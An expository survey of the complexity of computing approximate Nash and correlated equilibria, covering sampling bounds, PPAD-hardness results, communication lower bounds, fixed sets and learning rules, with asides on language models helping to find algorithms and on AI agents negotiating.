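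Fixing ε makes the problem easier, and a method known since 2003 finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time. But the best known polynomial-time method for two-player games guarantees only an ε of about 0.31, so a player may still gain a lot by deviating. And if each agent knows only its own payoffs, finding even an approximate equilibrium can take a great deal of communication, however fast the agents compute.

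### Sampling from an equilibrium

In a two-player game with *n* actions each, any Nash equilibrium can be sampled by drawing *k* actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy, allowing repeats. Each player then plays uniformly from their sample, so an action drawn three times gets probability 3/*k*. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003) proved in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* that if *k* is at least 12 ln *n* / ε², some pair of these samples is an ε-equilibrium and gives each player a payoff within ε of their payoff in the original equilibrium.

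The proof uses the fact that the average of many independent draws is usually close to its expected value. The payoff of any one of Row's actions against Column's sample is an average of *k* draws, each between 0 and 1, and its expected value is the action's payoff against Column's full equilibrium strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the chance that the sample overstates this payoff by ε/2 or more is at most e^(−*k*ε²/2). With *k* = 12 ln *n* / ε², that is *n*⁻⁶. The players have 2*n* actions between them, so the chance that any action's payoff is overstated by that much is at most 2*n*⁻⁵. A similar calculation bounds the chance that either player's own payoff changes by ε/2 or more. If none of these errors occurs, no action beats a player's sampled strategy by more than ε. For *n* = 1,000, the chances of failure add up to less than one in 3,000, so samples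 that work must exist.

Simplifying an equilibrium by sampling requires already having the equilibrium. Someone who doesn't have it can check every possible pair of samples instead. There are at most *n*²ᵏ pairs, so for a fixed ε the running time is *n* raised to a multiple of ln *n*, which is quasi-polynomial. The search covers approximations to every equilibrium of the game, including the best.

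At realistic sizes the method is less useful than the formula suggests, and it can be far slower than finding an exact equilibrium by brute force. With *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ln *n* is about 6.9 and *k* is about 8,290. The sample is more than eight times as large as the set of actions, so it can include every action, and there are about 10²⁷⁵⁰ pairs of samples to try. The brute-force method solves a linear program for every pair of sets of actions that the players might use, and it finds an exact equilibrium in about 10⁶⁰² attempts.

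With ε = 0.1, *k* falls below *n* only when there are more than about 11,200 actions. With a million actions, *k* is about 16,600, less than 2% of *n*. The sampling search is then much the shorter of the two, but the number of pairs still has more than 70,000 digits. A tighter proof might reduce the constant 12, but the sample size has to grow with *n*. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou note in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* that, in general, players cannot achieve any ε below one half unless they randomise over more than log *n* actions.

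The logarithm comes from the need to make deviation unattractive. Lipton and colleagues show that 5/ε² draws are enough if the players want only the payoffs of some pair of strategies and don't need the simplified version to be stable. For ε = 0.1, that is 500 draws, however many actions there are. The original strategies need not be an equilibrium. Lipton and colleagues suggest that two players with enormous numbers of actions could sign a "bilateral treaty" to use only a short list of them, which each could monitor during play.

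### A matching lower bound

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gave strong evidence that no method is much faster than the sampling search. He showed that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium takes time *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1−o(1)), where o(1) goes to zero as *n* grows. The result assumes PPAD-ETH, the unproven hypothesis that End of the Line takes time exponential in the size of its circuits.

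The running time follows from the size of the game in the proof. Rubinstein turns an End of the Line instance of size *m* into a game in which each player has roughly 2 to the power √*m* actions. If *n* is the number of actions, then log₂ *n* is about √*m*, so *m* is about (log₂ *n*)². Under PPAD-ETH, solving the instance takes 2ᵐ steps, which is about *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. A reduction to a much smaller game is unlikely, because the sampling search could then solve End of the Line faster than PPAD-ETH allows.

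Like the older proofs, Rubinstein's turns paths into lines in a cube and defines a function on the cube that has approximate fixed points only at the ends of the lines. The older proofs placed consecutive nodes next to each other, so a point could be nearly fixed in most coordinates without being near an end. Rubinstein took each node's position from an error-correcting code, which keeps different nodes far apart. An approximate fixed point can therefore be wrong in a small share of its coordinates and still be enough to find the end of a path.

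Two players, Alice and Bob, then each represent a point in the cube by their mixed strategies. Alice wants her point to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to match the function's output at Alice's point. Both are satisfied only at a fixed point. A single action can record only about √*m* bits, but the function depends on the whole point, so Rubinstein had to design a function whose outputs a player can work out from small pieces of the input. He used tools from the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, which a checker can test by reading only a small part of the proof.

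The theorem gives no value for ε. In the proof, ε is among the smallest in a series of constants, each much smaller than the next, so it is presumably tiny. Nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can reach 0.2 or 0.1.

The sampling search's running time has an exponent proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples the exponent. Earlier lower bounds left open whether an exponent proportional to 1/ε would be enough. Golowich (2026) rules this out in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, assuming PPAD-ETH and a second conjecture about PPAD. If both hold, the 2003 sampling search is close to optimal for nearly every ε at which it is useful.

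### What polynomial-time algorithms guarantee

Some guarantees are easy to get. An algorithm that Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou published in 2006 finds a ½-equilibrium of any two-player game in three steps:

1. Pick any row.
2. Let Column play a best reply to it.
3. Let Row play the original row half the time and a best reply to Column's action the other half.

Row uses a best reply half the time, so it can gain at most ½ by switching. Column's action is a best reply to the action Row uses the other half of the time, so Column can also gain at most ½. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, suppose the algorithm starts with Row showing heads. Column then shows tails, and Row mixes heads and tails equally. Row wins half the time but could win every time by always showing tails, so the result is a ½-equilibrium but not a closer approximation.

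Later algorithms reduced the guarantee to 0.382 and then 0.364, and in 2007 Tsaknakis and Spirakis reduced it to 0.3393. Their method minimises the larger of the two players' *regrets*, where a player's regret is the most it could gain by switching strategies. If one player's strategy stays fixed, the larger regret is a bowl-shaped function of the other's strategy, so moving downhill leads to the minimum. When both strategies vary, the search can get stuck at a point where no small change helps but the regret is still large. The calculation at that point also produces a near-best reply for each player, which the algorithm mixes with the strategies where it got stuck.

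Nobody improved on this for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3. Both guarantees are tight, meaning that the algorithms do that badly on some games, so a better analysis of the same algorithms could not lower them.

Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, report a guarantee of about 0.30954. Their algorithm starts with the same downhill search. It then holds one player's strategy fixed and uses a linear program to find the opponent's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two players' regrets. The program also yields an extra strategy for the first player, which the algorithm uses in a second round of the same operation. Another step searches all mixtures of the original strategies and replies. Together, these steps produce five candidate pairs, and the algorithm returns the best one. The proof shows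 that at least one of the five has a regret of at most 0.30954, plus an error that the user can make as small as desired.

Games with more structure allow better guarantees. A game is symmetric if the players have the same options and swapping roles swaps their payoffs, as in Chicken. For these games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives a guarantee of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. If every row of each payoff table is a combination of the same few rows, Lipton and colleagues show how to find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

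### What an ε of 0.3 means for the players

An ε of 0.3 means a player may be able to gain up to 30% of the range of payoffs by breaking the arrangement. If a joint venture could bring a partner anything from nothing to $10 million, that partner could gain as much as $3 million by cheating, and few people would call such an arrangement stable.

In Chicken, the guarantee doesn't rule out any pair of strategies. The payoffs run from 0 to 7, and neither driver can ever gain more than 2 points by switching, which is about 0.286 after rescaling. Every pair of strategies is therefore a 0.3-equilibrium, including the one in which both drivers drive on and crash.

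A large ε can also allow good outcomes that nobody would expect selfish players to keep to. For example, mutual cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma might give each player 0.75 and mutual defection 0.25, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is then a 0.25-equilibrium, so an algorithm guaranteed to find one could return it, even though either player would get a third more by defecting alone. The players could remove the temptation by each leaving a deposit of 0.3 that they forfeit if they defect, but players who can enforce deposits could probably enforce a contract to cooperate instead.

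These guarantees describe the worst case. An algorithm may find a much better approximation in a particular game, and the agents can easily compute how much each would gain by deviating from it. But if that gain is 0.3, they have no general fast method for reducing it.

### Algorithms that language models helped to find

Large language models have contributed to several of these results. *Discovering Expert-Level Nash Equilibrium Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Li and Deng, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) presents a system called LegoNE. A language model writes a candidate algorithm by combining building blocks, such as "find a best reply" or "mix these two strategies equally". A separate program then calculates the ε that the candidate guarantees and returns it to the model, which writes another candidate.

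The program derives the guarantee from what each line of the algorithm ensures, because testing examples could not cover every possible game. For example, if a strategy is a best reply, no other strategy earns more against the same opponent. The program applies these facts only to the few strategies that the algorithm constructs, which gives a finite list of inequalities between payoffs. It then treats the payoffs as unknowns and finds the largest regret that the inequalities permit. Every game satisfies the inequalities, so no game can produce a larger regret. The bound may be too pessimistic, since some solutions of the inequalities might not correspond to any game.

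Li and colleagues first tested the program on the known algorithms for two and three players, and it reproduced the published guarantees to about five decimal places, in under 80 seconds each. They then gave a language model only the building blocks available before 2007. After two rounds of feedback, it produced an algorithm with a guarantee of 1/3, which human researchers had not reached until 2022. For three players, the best known guarantee was 0.6, and after eleven rounds the model produced an algorithm with a guarantee of 1/2.

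The comparison with fifteen years of human work somewhat overstates the model's achievement. People chose the building blocks and wrote the prompts, knowing which ideas had proved useful. The model may also have seen the 2022 algorithm in training, although its own algorithm had a different structure. The three-player result is better evidence of discovery, because no published algorithm matched it and, unlike earlier three-player methods, it did not extend a two-player one.

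Li and Li set the two-player record using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which proposed and refined candidate algorithms and developed the proof. They began after reading a preprint by Davit Gondauri that claimed to beat 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and wanted a more substantial improvement. Golowich states that GPT-5.6 Sol generated his lower-bound results. Better algorithms may well bring ε below 0.3, but if PPAD-ETH holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring it below Rubinstein's constant, whether a person or an AI designs it.

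### More than two players

Guarantees get worse as players are added. A general conversion turns an algorithm that guarantees an ε of α for some number of players into one that guarantees 1/(2 − α) for one more player. Starting from ½ for three players, it gives 2/3 for four, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten. An ε of 1 guarantees nothing, since any set of strategies satisfies it.

*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under PPAD-ETH, no constant ε below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players, a possibility theorists had wondered about. For each such ε, there is some fixed number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. This remains true even if a fixed fraction of the players, such as half, could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

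The proof uses a contest built around an ordinary game. Each contestant submits a list of complete combinations of actions in the original game, one for each round. In every round, a combination scores well if its actions would earn high payoffs in the original game against the mixture of combinations the contestants submitted. Low-scoring entries then lose weight until the total weight falls to a fixed fraction of what it was. A contestant gets 1 if its list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise. Because the total weight shrinks every round, only a small share of the contestants can get 1.

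Now suppose the contestants are playing a 0.9-equilibrium of the contest. If most of the mixture in some round consists of near-best replies to the mixture itself, then players of the original game who drew their actions independently from that mixture would be close to equilibrium, with a small ε. If no round is like this, every round has enough bad entries to absorb the loss of weight. Any contestant who submitted the list of best replies, one for each round, would then almost certainly keep its full weight and receive 1, so its expected payoff would be nearly 1. Since the contestants' average payoff is close to 0, their average gain from switching to that list would be more than 0.9, which a 0.9-equilibrium does not allow. So even a very poor approximate equilibrium of the contest gives a good one for the original game.

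The number of contestants depends on ε but not on how many actions the original players have, so the contest's payoff table stays polynomial in size. A fast method that achieves ε = 0.99 for every fixed number of players would therefore yield one that achieves ε = 0.01.

The result needs many players when ε is large. A known polynomial-time algorithm achieves ε = 1 − 1/*k* for *k* players, so hardness at ε = 0.9 requires more than ten players. The contests also offer little scope for cooperation, since for ε = 0.9 the average payoff can never exceed 0.05. Adding bonuses of up to 1 that depend only on the other players' actions would again make large gains possible, but rescaling the payoffs would then halve ε, so these more cooperative games are hard only for ε below about ½.

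Even quasi-polynomial time may not be enough for games with many players and a succinct description. Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard in succinct games where each player has just two actions, even if a small fraction of the players may be dissatisfied. Deng and colleagues report that other researchers found a sharp threshold for networks in which each player has two actions and its payoff depends only on its neighbours. If everyone tosses a fair coin, each player takes its better action half the time, so this is always a ½-equilibrium, but guaranteeing anything better is PPAD-hard.

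### When each player knows only its own payoffs

The lower bounds so far concern computation and depend on unproven hypotheses. Other results concern how much information the players must exchange when each initially knows only its own payoffs. These results hold even if the players have unlimited computing power, and they require no assumption about PPAD or NP.

Economists reached this question through the study of learning. An adjustment process is *uncoupled* if how each player changes its strategy does not depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on their actions. Most simple models of learning are uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell studied deterministic processes in which the players' current strategies determine how they will change next. They proved that no uncoupled process of this kind always converges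 to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players can find an equilibrium if they have both randomness and memory. If the game has a pure equilibrium, remembering the last two periods is enough. For example, each player could repeat its action if nobody's action changed between those two periods and its own was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. Eventually the players will play a pure equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and from then on nobody will change action.

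But the wait may be very long. With 30 players and two actions each, there are about a billion combinations of actions, and perhaps only one is an equilibrium. In *How long to equilibrium?* (2010), Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour asked whether faster uncoupled processes exist. They measured the communication required, because players in an uncoupled process learn about each other's payoffs only from each other's actions. If reaching equilibrium requires a million bits and each round reveals twenty, the process must last at least 50,000 rounds.

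Hart and Mansour found that reaching an exact equilibrium can require communication exponential in the number of players. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out a limitation of their proof for mixed equilibria. The proof uses a game whose equilibrium probabilities take exponentially many digits to write down, but an approximate equilibrium does not need such precision.

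Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, were the first to prove lower bounds on the communication needed to find approximate equilibria. With *n* players and two actions each, the communication required is exponential in *n* for some constant ε, even if a fraction ε of the players need not be close to best-responding. With two players and *N* actions each, it is at least *N* to some small fixed power. Göös and Rubinstein raised that power almost to 2 in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018). It cannot be much higher, because each player has only *N*² payoffs and could send them all.

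The bounds for many actions and for many players have very different practical consequences:

| | Payoffs each player holds | Communication needed in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, *N* actions each | *N*² | nearly *N*² bits | *N* = 1,000: a million payoffs |
| *n* players, two actions each | 2ⁿ | exponential in *n* | *n* = 100: about 10³⁰ payoffs |

For two players, the bound means that negotiating an approximate equilibrium cannot in general take much less communication than disclosing all the payoffs. But a million payoffs, at one byte each, take up a megabyte, which two computers can exchange in well under a second. The bound seriously limits agents that can only watch each other act. With 1,000 actions, each player's choice reveals at most about ten bits per round, so learning an equilibrium could take tens of thousands of rounds, ignoring the constants in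 the theorem. Roughgarden concludes more generally in his Barbados lectures that no uncoupled process reaches an approximate equilibrium quickly in every two-player game.

A group of 100 players cannot fully disclose arbitrary payoffs. Rubinstein proved a related bound: an algorithm that learns payoffs by querying them one at a time needs a number of queries exponential in the number of players. This would matter if agents had to run a compute-intensive simulation to learn the payoffs from each combination of actions.

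### Could agents just share their payoffs?

No agent could store 10³⁰ unrelated payoffs, so an agent with preferences over that many outcomes must hold them in a shorter form, such as a formula, a program or a neural network. A hundred agents could send each other these descriptions with fairly little communication. The exponential communication bound does not rule this out, because it concerns payoffs that may have no short description. But the agents would then face a succinct game, for which finding even an approximate equilibrium can be PPAD-hard.

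The agents might also lie. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken report their payoffs to a program, which computes an equilibrium and tells each driver its strategy. Suppose also that when both are honest, the program selects the mixed equilibrium because it treats the drivers alike. Each then gets about 4.67. But if Row falsely claims that a crash would give it 3 instead of 0, then in the reported game Row does better to drive on whatever Column does. The only equilibrium of that game is for Row to drive on and Column to yield, which gives Row 7 and Column 2.

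The lie is hard to detect because the crash never happens, so Column never sees Row's true payoff from one. Neither driver wants to deviate either, because the outcome is also an equilibrium of the true game. But if both drivers tell the same lie, the only equilibrium of the reported game is for both to drive on. If they follow the program's instructions, they crash and get 0.

Deciding what to report is therefore another game of Chicken. Each driver does best by lying while the other is honest, and both do worst if both lie. Sharing payoffs has moved the conflict to the earlier stage of reporting them. The same can happen in other games where the players prefer different equilibria, but not in games of pure common interest, where nobody gains by misleading the others.

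Agents that could verify each other's payoffs, for example by inspecting copies as Clifton suggests, would have less opportunity to lie. But they would have to verify what an agent would lose in outcomes that never occur, and Dafoe's worry about hidden backdoors applies too. Agents that passed inspection would still have to compute an equilibrium of the game they had disclosed.

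## When correlated equilibria are easy to compute and when they are not

Agents that have disclosed their payoffs may not need a Nash equilibrium. If a source they all trust can send each of them a private signal, they can play a correlated equilibrium, which is often much easier to compute. When a game's payoffs are listed in a table, a linear program finds the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare in polynomial time. This advantage shrinks when agents choose long plans instead of single actions, because the number of possible plans is exponential. Results from late 2026 show that in some games of this kind, finding a precise correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

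### The linear program

In Chicken, the signal source has to choose four probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that it tells both drivers to yield, *b* that it tells only Row to yield, *c* that it tells only Column to yield, and *d* that it tells both to drive on. Obeying must pay each driver at least as much as disobeying:

- When Row hears "yield", 6*a* + 2*b* ≥ 7*a*, so *a* ≤ 2*b*.
- When Row hears "drive on", 7*c* ≥ 6*c* + 2*d*, so *c* ≥ 2*d*.
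- When Column hears "yield", 6*a* + 2*c* ≥ 7*a*, so *a* ≤ 2*c*.
- When Column hears "drive on", 7*b* ≥ 6*b* + 2*d*, so *b* ≥ 2*d*.

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Subject to these conditions, the program maximises welfare, which is 12*a* + 9*b* + 9*c*.

This program is small enough to solve by hand. Adding the two conditions for "yield" gives *a* ≤ *b* + *c*, so *a* can be at most 1/2. Welfare equals 9(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 3*a*, so it is at most 9 + 1.5 = 10.5. Only one distribution reaches this limit: *a* = 1/2, *b* = *c* = 1/4 and *d* = 0. This is the signal described earlier, which gives each driver 5.25.

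For any two-player table game, let *p*ᵢⱼ be the probability of recommending row *i* and column *j*. Row's obedience conditions are Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(*A*ᵢⱼ − *A*ₖⱼ) ≥ 0 for every pair of rows *i* and *k*, and Column's are similar. A Nash equilibrium also requires *p*ᵢⱼ to be the product *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ, and linear programming cannot handle such products. A correlated equilibrium does not require this, so a linear program can find one. With 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 unknowns and 19,800 obedience conditions, which is small for modern software.

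The signals have to be private. If Row overheard Column's signal to yield, Row would always drive on. With only public signals, such as a coin toss that both drivers see, the drivers have to play a Nash equilibrium after each signal, so their expected welfare cannot exceed about 9.33, the welfare of the best Nash equilibrium. Choosing the signals also requires knowing the payoffs, which brings back the problem of agents lying about them.

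### Learning a correlated equilibrium

Agents can also approach a correlated equilibrium by playing repeatedly and learning from past rounds. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned, on average, by playing one fixed action in every past round. No-regret learning rules push regret towards zero whatever the other players do.

Suppose a signal source picks one past round at random and tells each player to repeat their action from that round. If every player's regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by committing to a fixed action before hearing the signal. The record of play is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

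A coarse correlated equilibrium can leave players obvious gains from disobeying their recommendations. Suppose a mediator tells both players of rock–paper–scissors to play the same action, chosen uniformly at random, so that they always tie if they obey. Any fixed action would also break even on average, so neither player has regret. But a player told to play rock knows the opponent was told the same, and can win by playing paper.

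*Swap regret* also counts this kind of mistake, by measuring how much a player would have gained from a rule such as "whenever I played rock, play paper instead, and whenever I played paper, play scissors". If every player's swap regret is small, the record of play is an approximate correlated equilibrium. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell published a simple way to achieve this, in which a player switches from one action to another with probability proportional to its regret for not having done so earlier. In games with two actions per player, such as Chicken, coarse correlated equilibria and correlated equilibria are the same, since committing to one action only changes what a player does when it is told to play the other.

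These rules are uncoupled, meaning that no player needs to know another's payoffs, but they still work quickly. Hart and Nisan's *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2013) reports that *n* players with *m* actions each reach an ε-correlated equilibrium within 16 ln(2*nm*)/ε² rounds with probability at least one half. For 100 players with two actions each and ε = 0.1, that is about 9,600 rounds, although the game has about 10³⁰ combinations of actions. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of such a game can take exponentially many payoff queries.

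Hart and Nisan also show that this speed depends on both randomness and approximation. An algorithm that learns payoffs by querying one combination of actions at a time needs exponentially many queries if it is deterministic, even for ε = 1/2. If it must find an exact equilibrium, the number of queries plus the length of its answer is exponential, even with randomisation.

Learning does not guarantee a good equilibrium. Two drivers who always play the mixed Nash equilibrium of Chicken have no regret on average, but they crash one time in nine.

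### Ellipsoid against hope

An exact method exists for many succinct games, if the algorithm can obtain expected payoffs under mixed strategies. With *n* players and *m* actions each, the linear program has *m*ⁿ unknowns, too many to write down, but only *nm*(*m* − 1) obedience conditions. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published an algorithm in 2008 that uses this imbalance.

They worked with the program's dual, a related problem that swaps the unknowns and the conditions. It has one unknown for each possible deviation, such as "when Row hears *yield*, it drives on". A solution would assign weights to the deviations so that their total weighted gain was positive at every combination of actions. No such weights exist, because if they did, every distribution would give some player a reason to disobey, and the game would have no correlated equilibrium.

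The algorithm searches for these impossible weights anyway, using the ellipsoid method. This method keeps a region that would have to contain any solution and repeatedly tests the region's centre as a candidate. To reject a candidate, the algorithm treats each player's weights as probabilities of switching between actions and finds a mixed strategy that the switching leaves unchanged. For example, if Row switches from yielding to driving on half the time, and from driving on to yielding every time, then yielding with probability 2/3 is such a strategy, because one third of the probability moves in each direction.

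If every player independently uses a strategy of this kind, no player gains on average by switching, so the weighted gain cannot be positive for every combination of actions. The algorithm uses this to cut away part of the region. After polynomially many cuts, the region is too small to contain a solution. Some mixture of the strategies collected along the way is then a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds it. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden named the method "ellipsoid against hope" because it searches for a solution that cannot exist.

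*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the two conditions that the method needs. The first, the *polynomial expectation property*, is that an algorithm can quickly compute each player's expected payoff when everyone randomises independently. This is easy in a network where each player's payoff depends on a few neighbours. The second, *polynomial type*, is that each player's number of pure strategies is at most polynomial in the size of the game's description. The method finds some correlated equilibrium, but finding a good one can be much harder.

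### When players choose plans

Many realistic games are not of polynomial type. A driver crossing a city of 20 by 20 blocks from corner to corner has about 138 billion shortest routes. An agent that must decide in advance what to do in each of 50 situations, with two options in each, has about 10¹⁵ plans. Correlated equilibrium requires that nobody gains by replacing any recommended plan with any other, so the number of obedience conditions is also enormous.

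Such strategies often have a compact geometric description. For example, a plan for what share of traffic to send along each road is a list of numbers that satisfy a few linear constraints. The set of all such lists is a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape that can have many dimensions. Its corners represent the pure strategies. A cube in *d* dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, but 2*d* inequalities are enough to describe it.

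Until recently nobody could prove that finding correlated equilibria in such games was hard. Standard proofs of PPAD-hardness do not work when any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, as is true of correlated equilibria.

### Fixed sets

Anagnostides and colleagues got around the difficulty with a new kind of solution. They call a finite set of points a *fixed set* of a function *f* if each point is a weighted average of the values of *f* at the points in the set. A single fixed point qualifies. For *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x* on the interval from 0 to 1, {0, 1} also qualifies, because *f* swaps the two points. So does {0, 0.4, 1}, because 0.4 is a weighted average of 0 and 1.

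The link to correlated equilibrium is an *imitation game*, like the one Alice and Bob play in Rubinstein's proof. One player picks a point *x* and another picks *y*, each from a *d*-dimensional cube. The payoffs are

*u*₁ = −‖*x* − *y*‖² and *u*₂ = −‖*y* − *f*(*x*)‖².

In a Nash equilibrium, *x* = *y* = *f*(*x*), so *x* is a fixed point. In a correlated equilibrium, each player knows only its own recommendation, so its best choice is the average of the point it is trying to match. Every recommended *x* is then an average of recommended values of *y*, each of which is an average of values of *f*(*x*). The recommended values of *x* therefore form a fixed set.

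The proof must still show that finding a fixed set is as hard as finding a fixed point, a problem already known to be PPAD-hard. It replaces *f* with a function *f*_α that moves each point only a fraction α of the way towards its image under *f*, which leaves the fixed points unchanged. If a short cycle consists of very small steps, all its points are close together, so *f* moves them by similar amounts. Those movements add up to zero around the cycle, so each must be close to zero, and every point on the cycle is nearly fixed.

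Slowing the function down is not enough for fixed sets in general. For example, a function might push each of 100 points evenly spaced around a circle outwards by 0.2% of the radius. Each point is then the midpoint of its two neighbours' images, so the points form a fixed set, although none of them is fixed and they are spread around the whole circle.

The proof therefore runs several copies of the function side by side at different speeds and requires the same averaging weights to work for all of them. An argument about entropy, a measure of how spread out those weights are, shows that at some speed the averaged points lie mostly close together. The reasoning about cycles then applies, so at least one of the points is an approximate fixed point. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set, so the game stays small. Anagnostides and colleagues had already proved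 hardness for sets of constant size in low dimensions. They credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the idea of using several speeds, and then simplified and rewrote the proof.

### How precise and how short the answer must be

The theorem concerns algorithms that list every combination of strategies the signal source might recommend. For any polynomial limit on the length of this list, there is a constant *c* such that finding an ε-correlated equilibrium with ε = 1/*d*ᶜ is PPAD-hard. If the limit is raised, the hardness result may require a smaller ε.

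A proof based on fixed sets needs some such condition, because applying *f* repeatedly from any starting point for about 1/ε steps produces an approximate fixed set. The errors cancel between successive steps, leaving only the difference between the two ends. For ε = 0.01, about 100 points are enough.

So if PPAD problems are hard, no algorithm can find correlated equilibria of all these games in time polynomial in *d* and the number of digits of precision. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in *d* and 1/ε, which would often be fast enough in practice. The problem remains hard if the list is replaced with a program that draws recommendations at random, although ε must again be small compared with the number of combinations the program might draw.

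The payoffs in the imitation game are quadratic in each player's own strategy. In routing games and many others, payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. To cover such games, the proof moves the quadratic part into the constraints. It gives each player extra coordinates that approximate *x*² by a chain of straight segments. Each additional coordinate doubles the number of segments and divides the error by four. A fixed number of extra players copy the first player's choices and supply the remaining products.

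For these games, Anagnostides and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness without further assumptions only when ε is exponentially small. To prove hardness at ε = 1/*N*ᶜ, where *N* is the length of the game's description, they assume the *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*. It is PPAD-hard to find values that approximately satisfy every gate in the arithmetic circuits used in PPAD proofs. The conjecture is that this remains hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail completely. OpenAI has claimed a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues treat the conjecture as open until human experts have checked the proof.

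### Learning long plans

Learning algorithms can find approximate correlated equilibria even when there are exponentially many pure strategies. For *N* pure strategies and an approximation error of ε, older methods needed on the order of *N*/ε² rounds. In 2024, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein, and separately Yuval Dagan and colleagues, published algorithms that need about (log *N*)^(1/ε) rounds, ignoring smaller factors. For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in the length of a strategy's description.

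With 50 yes-or-no decisions, log *N* is about 35. If we take the formula at face value, reaching ε = 0.25 takes about 1.4 million rounds, compared with more than 10¹⁶ for the older methods. But ε = 0.1 takes more than 10¹⁵ rounds, and ε = 0.01 takes about 10¹⁵⁴. These algorithms are therefore useful only for agents that tolerate large gains from disobedience.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that no learning rule can do much better in general. The paper studies extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence through a tree and may not see everything that has happened. In some of these games, a learner needs exponentially many rounds to guarantee a swap regret below the reciprocal of a polynomial in the size of the tree. The result requires no unproven assumption and holds even for learners with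 unlimited computing power.

The proof uses an opponent that rewards the learner for matching randomly chosen directions. A space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, so the learner cannot guess the next one from those it has seen. The bound as proved matters only for enormous trees, because its exponent grows with the fourteenth root of the number of endings, which is only about 2.7 for a million endings. The bound also applies only to guarantees that hold against every possible opponent, so it does not rule out computing an equilibrium quickly by another method.

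### Correlated equilibria in game trees

It is still unknown whether such a method exists for extensive-form games. A November 2026 draft by Cheval, Horn and colleagues, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, considers a signal source that gives each player a complete plan before play begins. It shows that if players never forget what they knew or did, finding an exact correlated equilibrium of this kind is in PPAD for any number of players, and is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player table game.

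Their method first computes a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, the step that requires solving a PPAD problem. With many players, independent mixing can produce exponentially many combinations of plans, so the method selects a much smaller list that leaves each player's gain from every deviation unchanged. For a game tree with 1,000 endings, this list contains at most 999,001 combinations. A linear program then adjusts their probabilities to make the equilibrium exact.

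Cheval and colleagues also prove a hardness result for two players, but only when the list must be about as short as their method guarantees. They combine an ordinary table game with a matching game in which each player picks one of *m* labels. One player wants the labels to match and the other wants them to differ. Each player's label must be completely unpredictable to the other, which takes at least *m*² combinations. If the list can be only slightly longer than that, the players' actions in the table game can hardly be correlated, so they must be close to a Nash equilibrium of that game.

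The proof therefore relies heavily on the limit on the list. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether the problem remains hard without that limit. Anagnostides and colleagues cite an efficient method for computing correlated equilibria in some other long interactions, such as Markov games with a fixed number of players and rounds.

### What this means for agents with long plans

Suppose two AI agents are negotiating how to respond to thousands of possible events over the coming years. Even with a signal source they both trust, they may not be able to compute a joint arrangement in which neither could gain noticeably by switching to a different plan. But they could change which signals the source sends them, or when they commit to following those signals.

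The source can reveal each instruction only when the agent needs it, and stop advising an agent that disobeys. Cheval and colleagues note that the resulting *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* can be computed in polynomial time. An agent that has seen only its next instruction knows less about what the other agent will do than one that has seen its whole plan, so it has fewer ways to profit from disobeying.

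Another option is for the agents to commit to following the source's recommendations before hearing them. They then need only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which ordinary no-regret learning can approximate efficiently even when there are exponentially many plans. Human negotiators might struggle to make such a commitment credible, but AI agents might manage it by handing control of their actions to a shared program, if each could verify that the other had done so.

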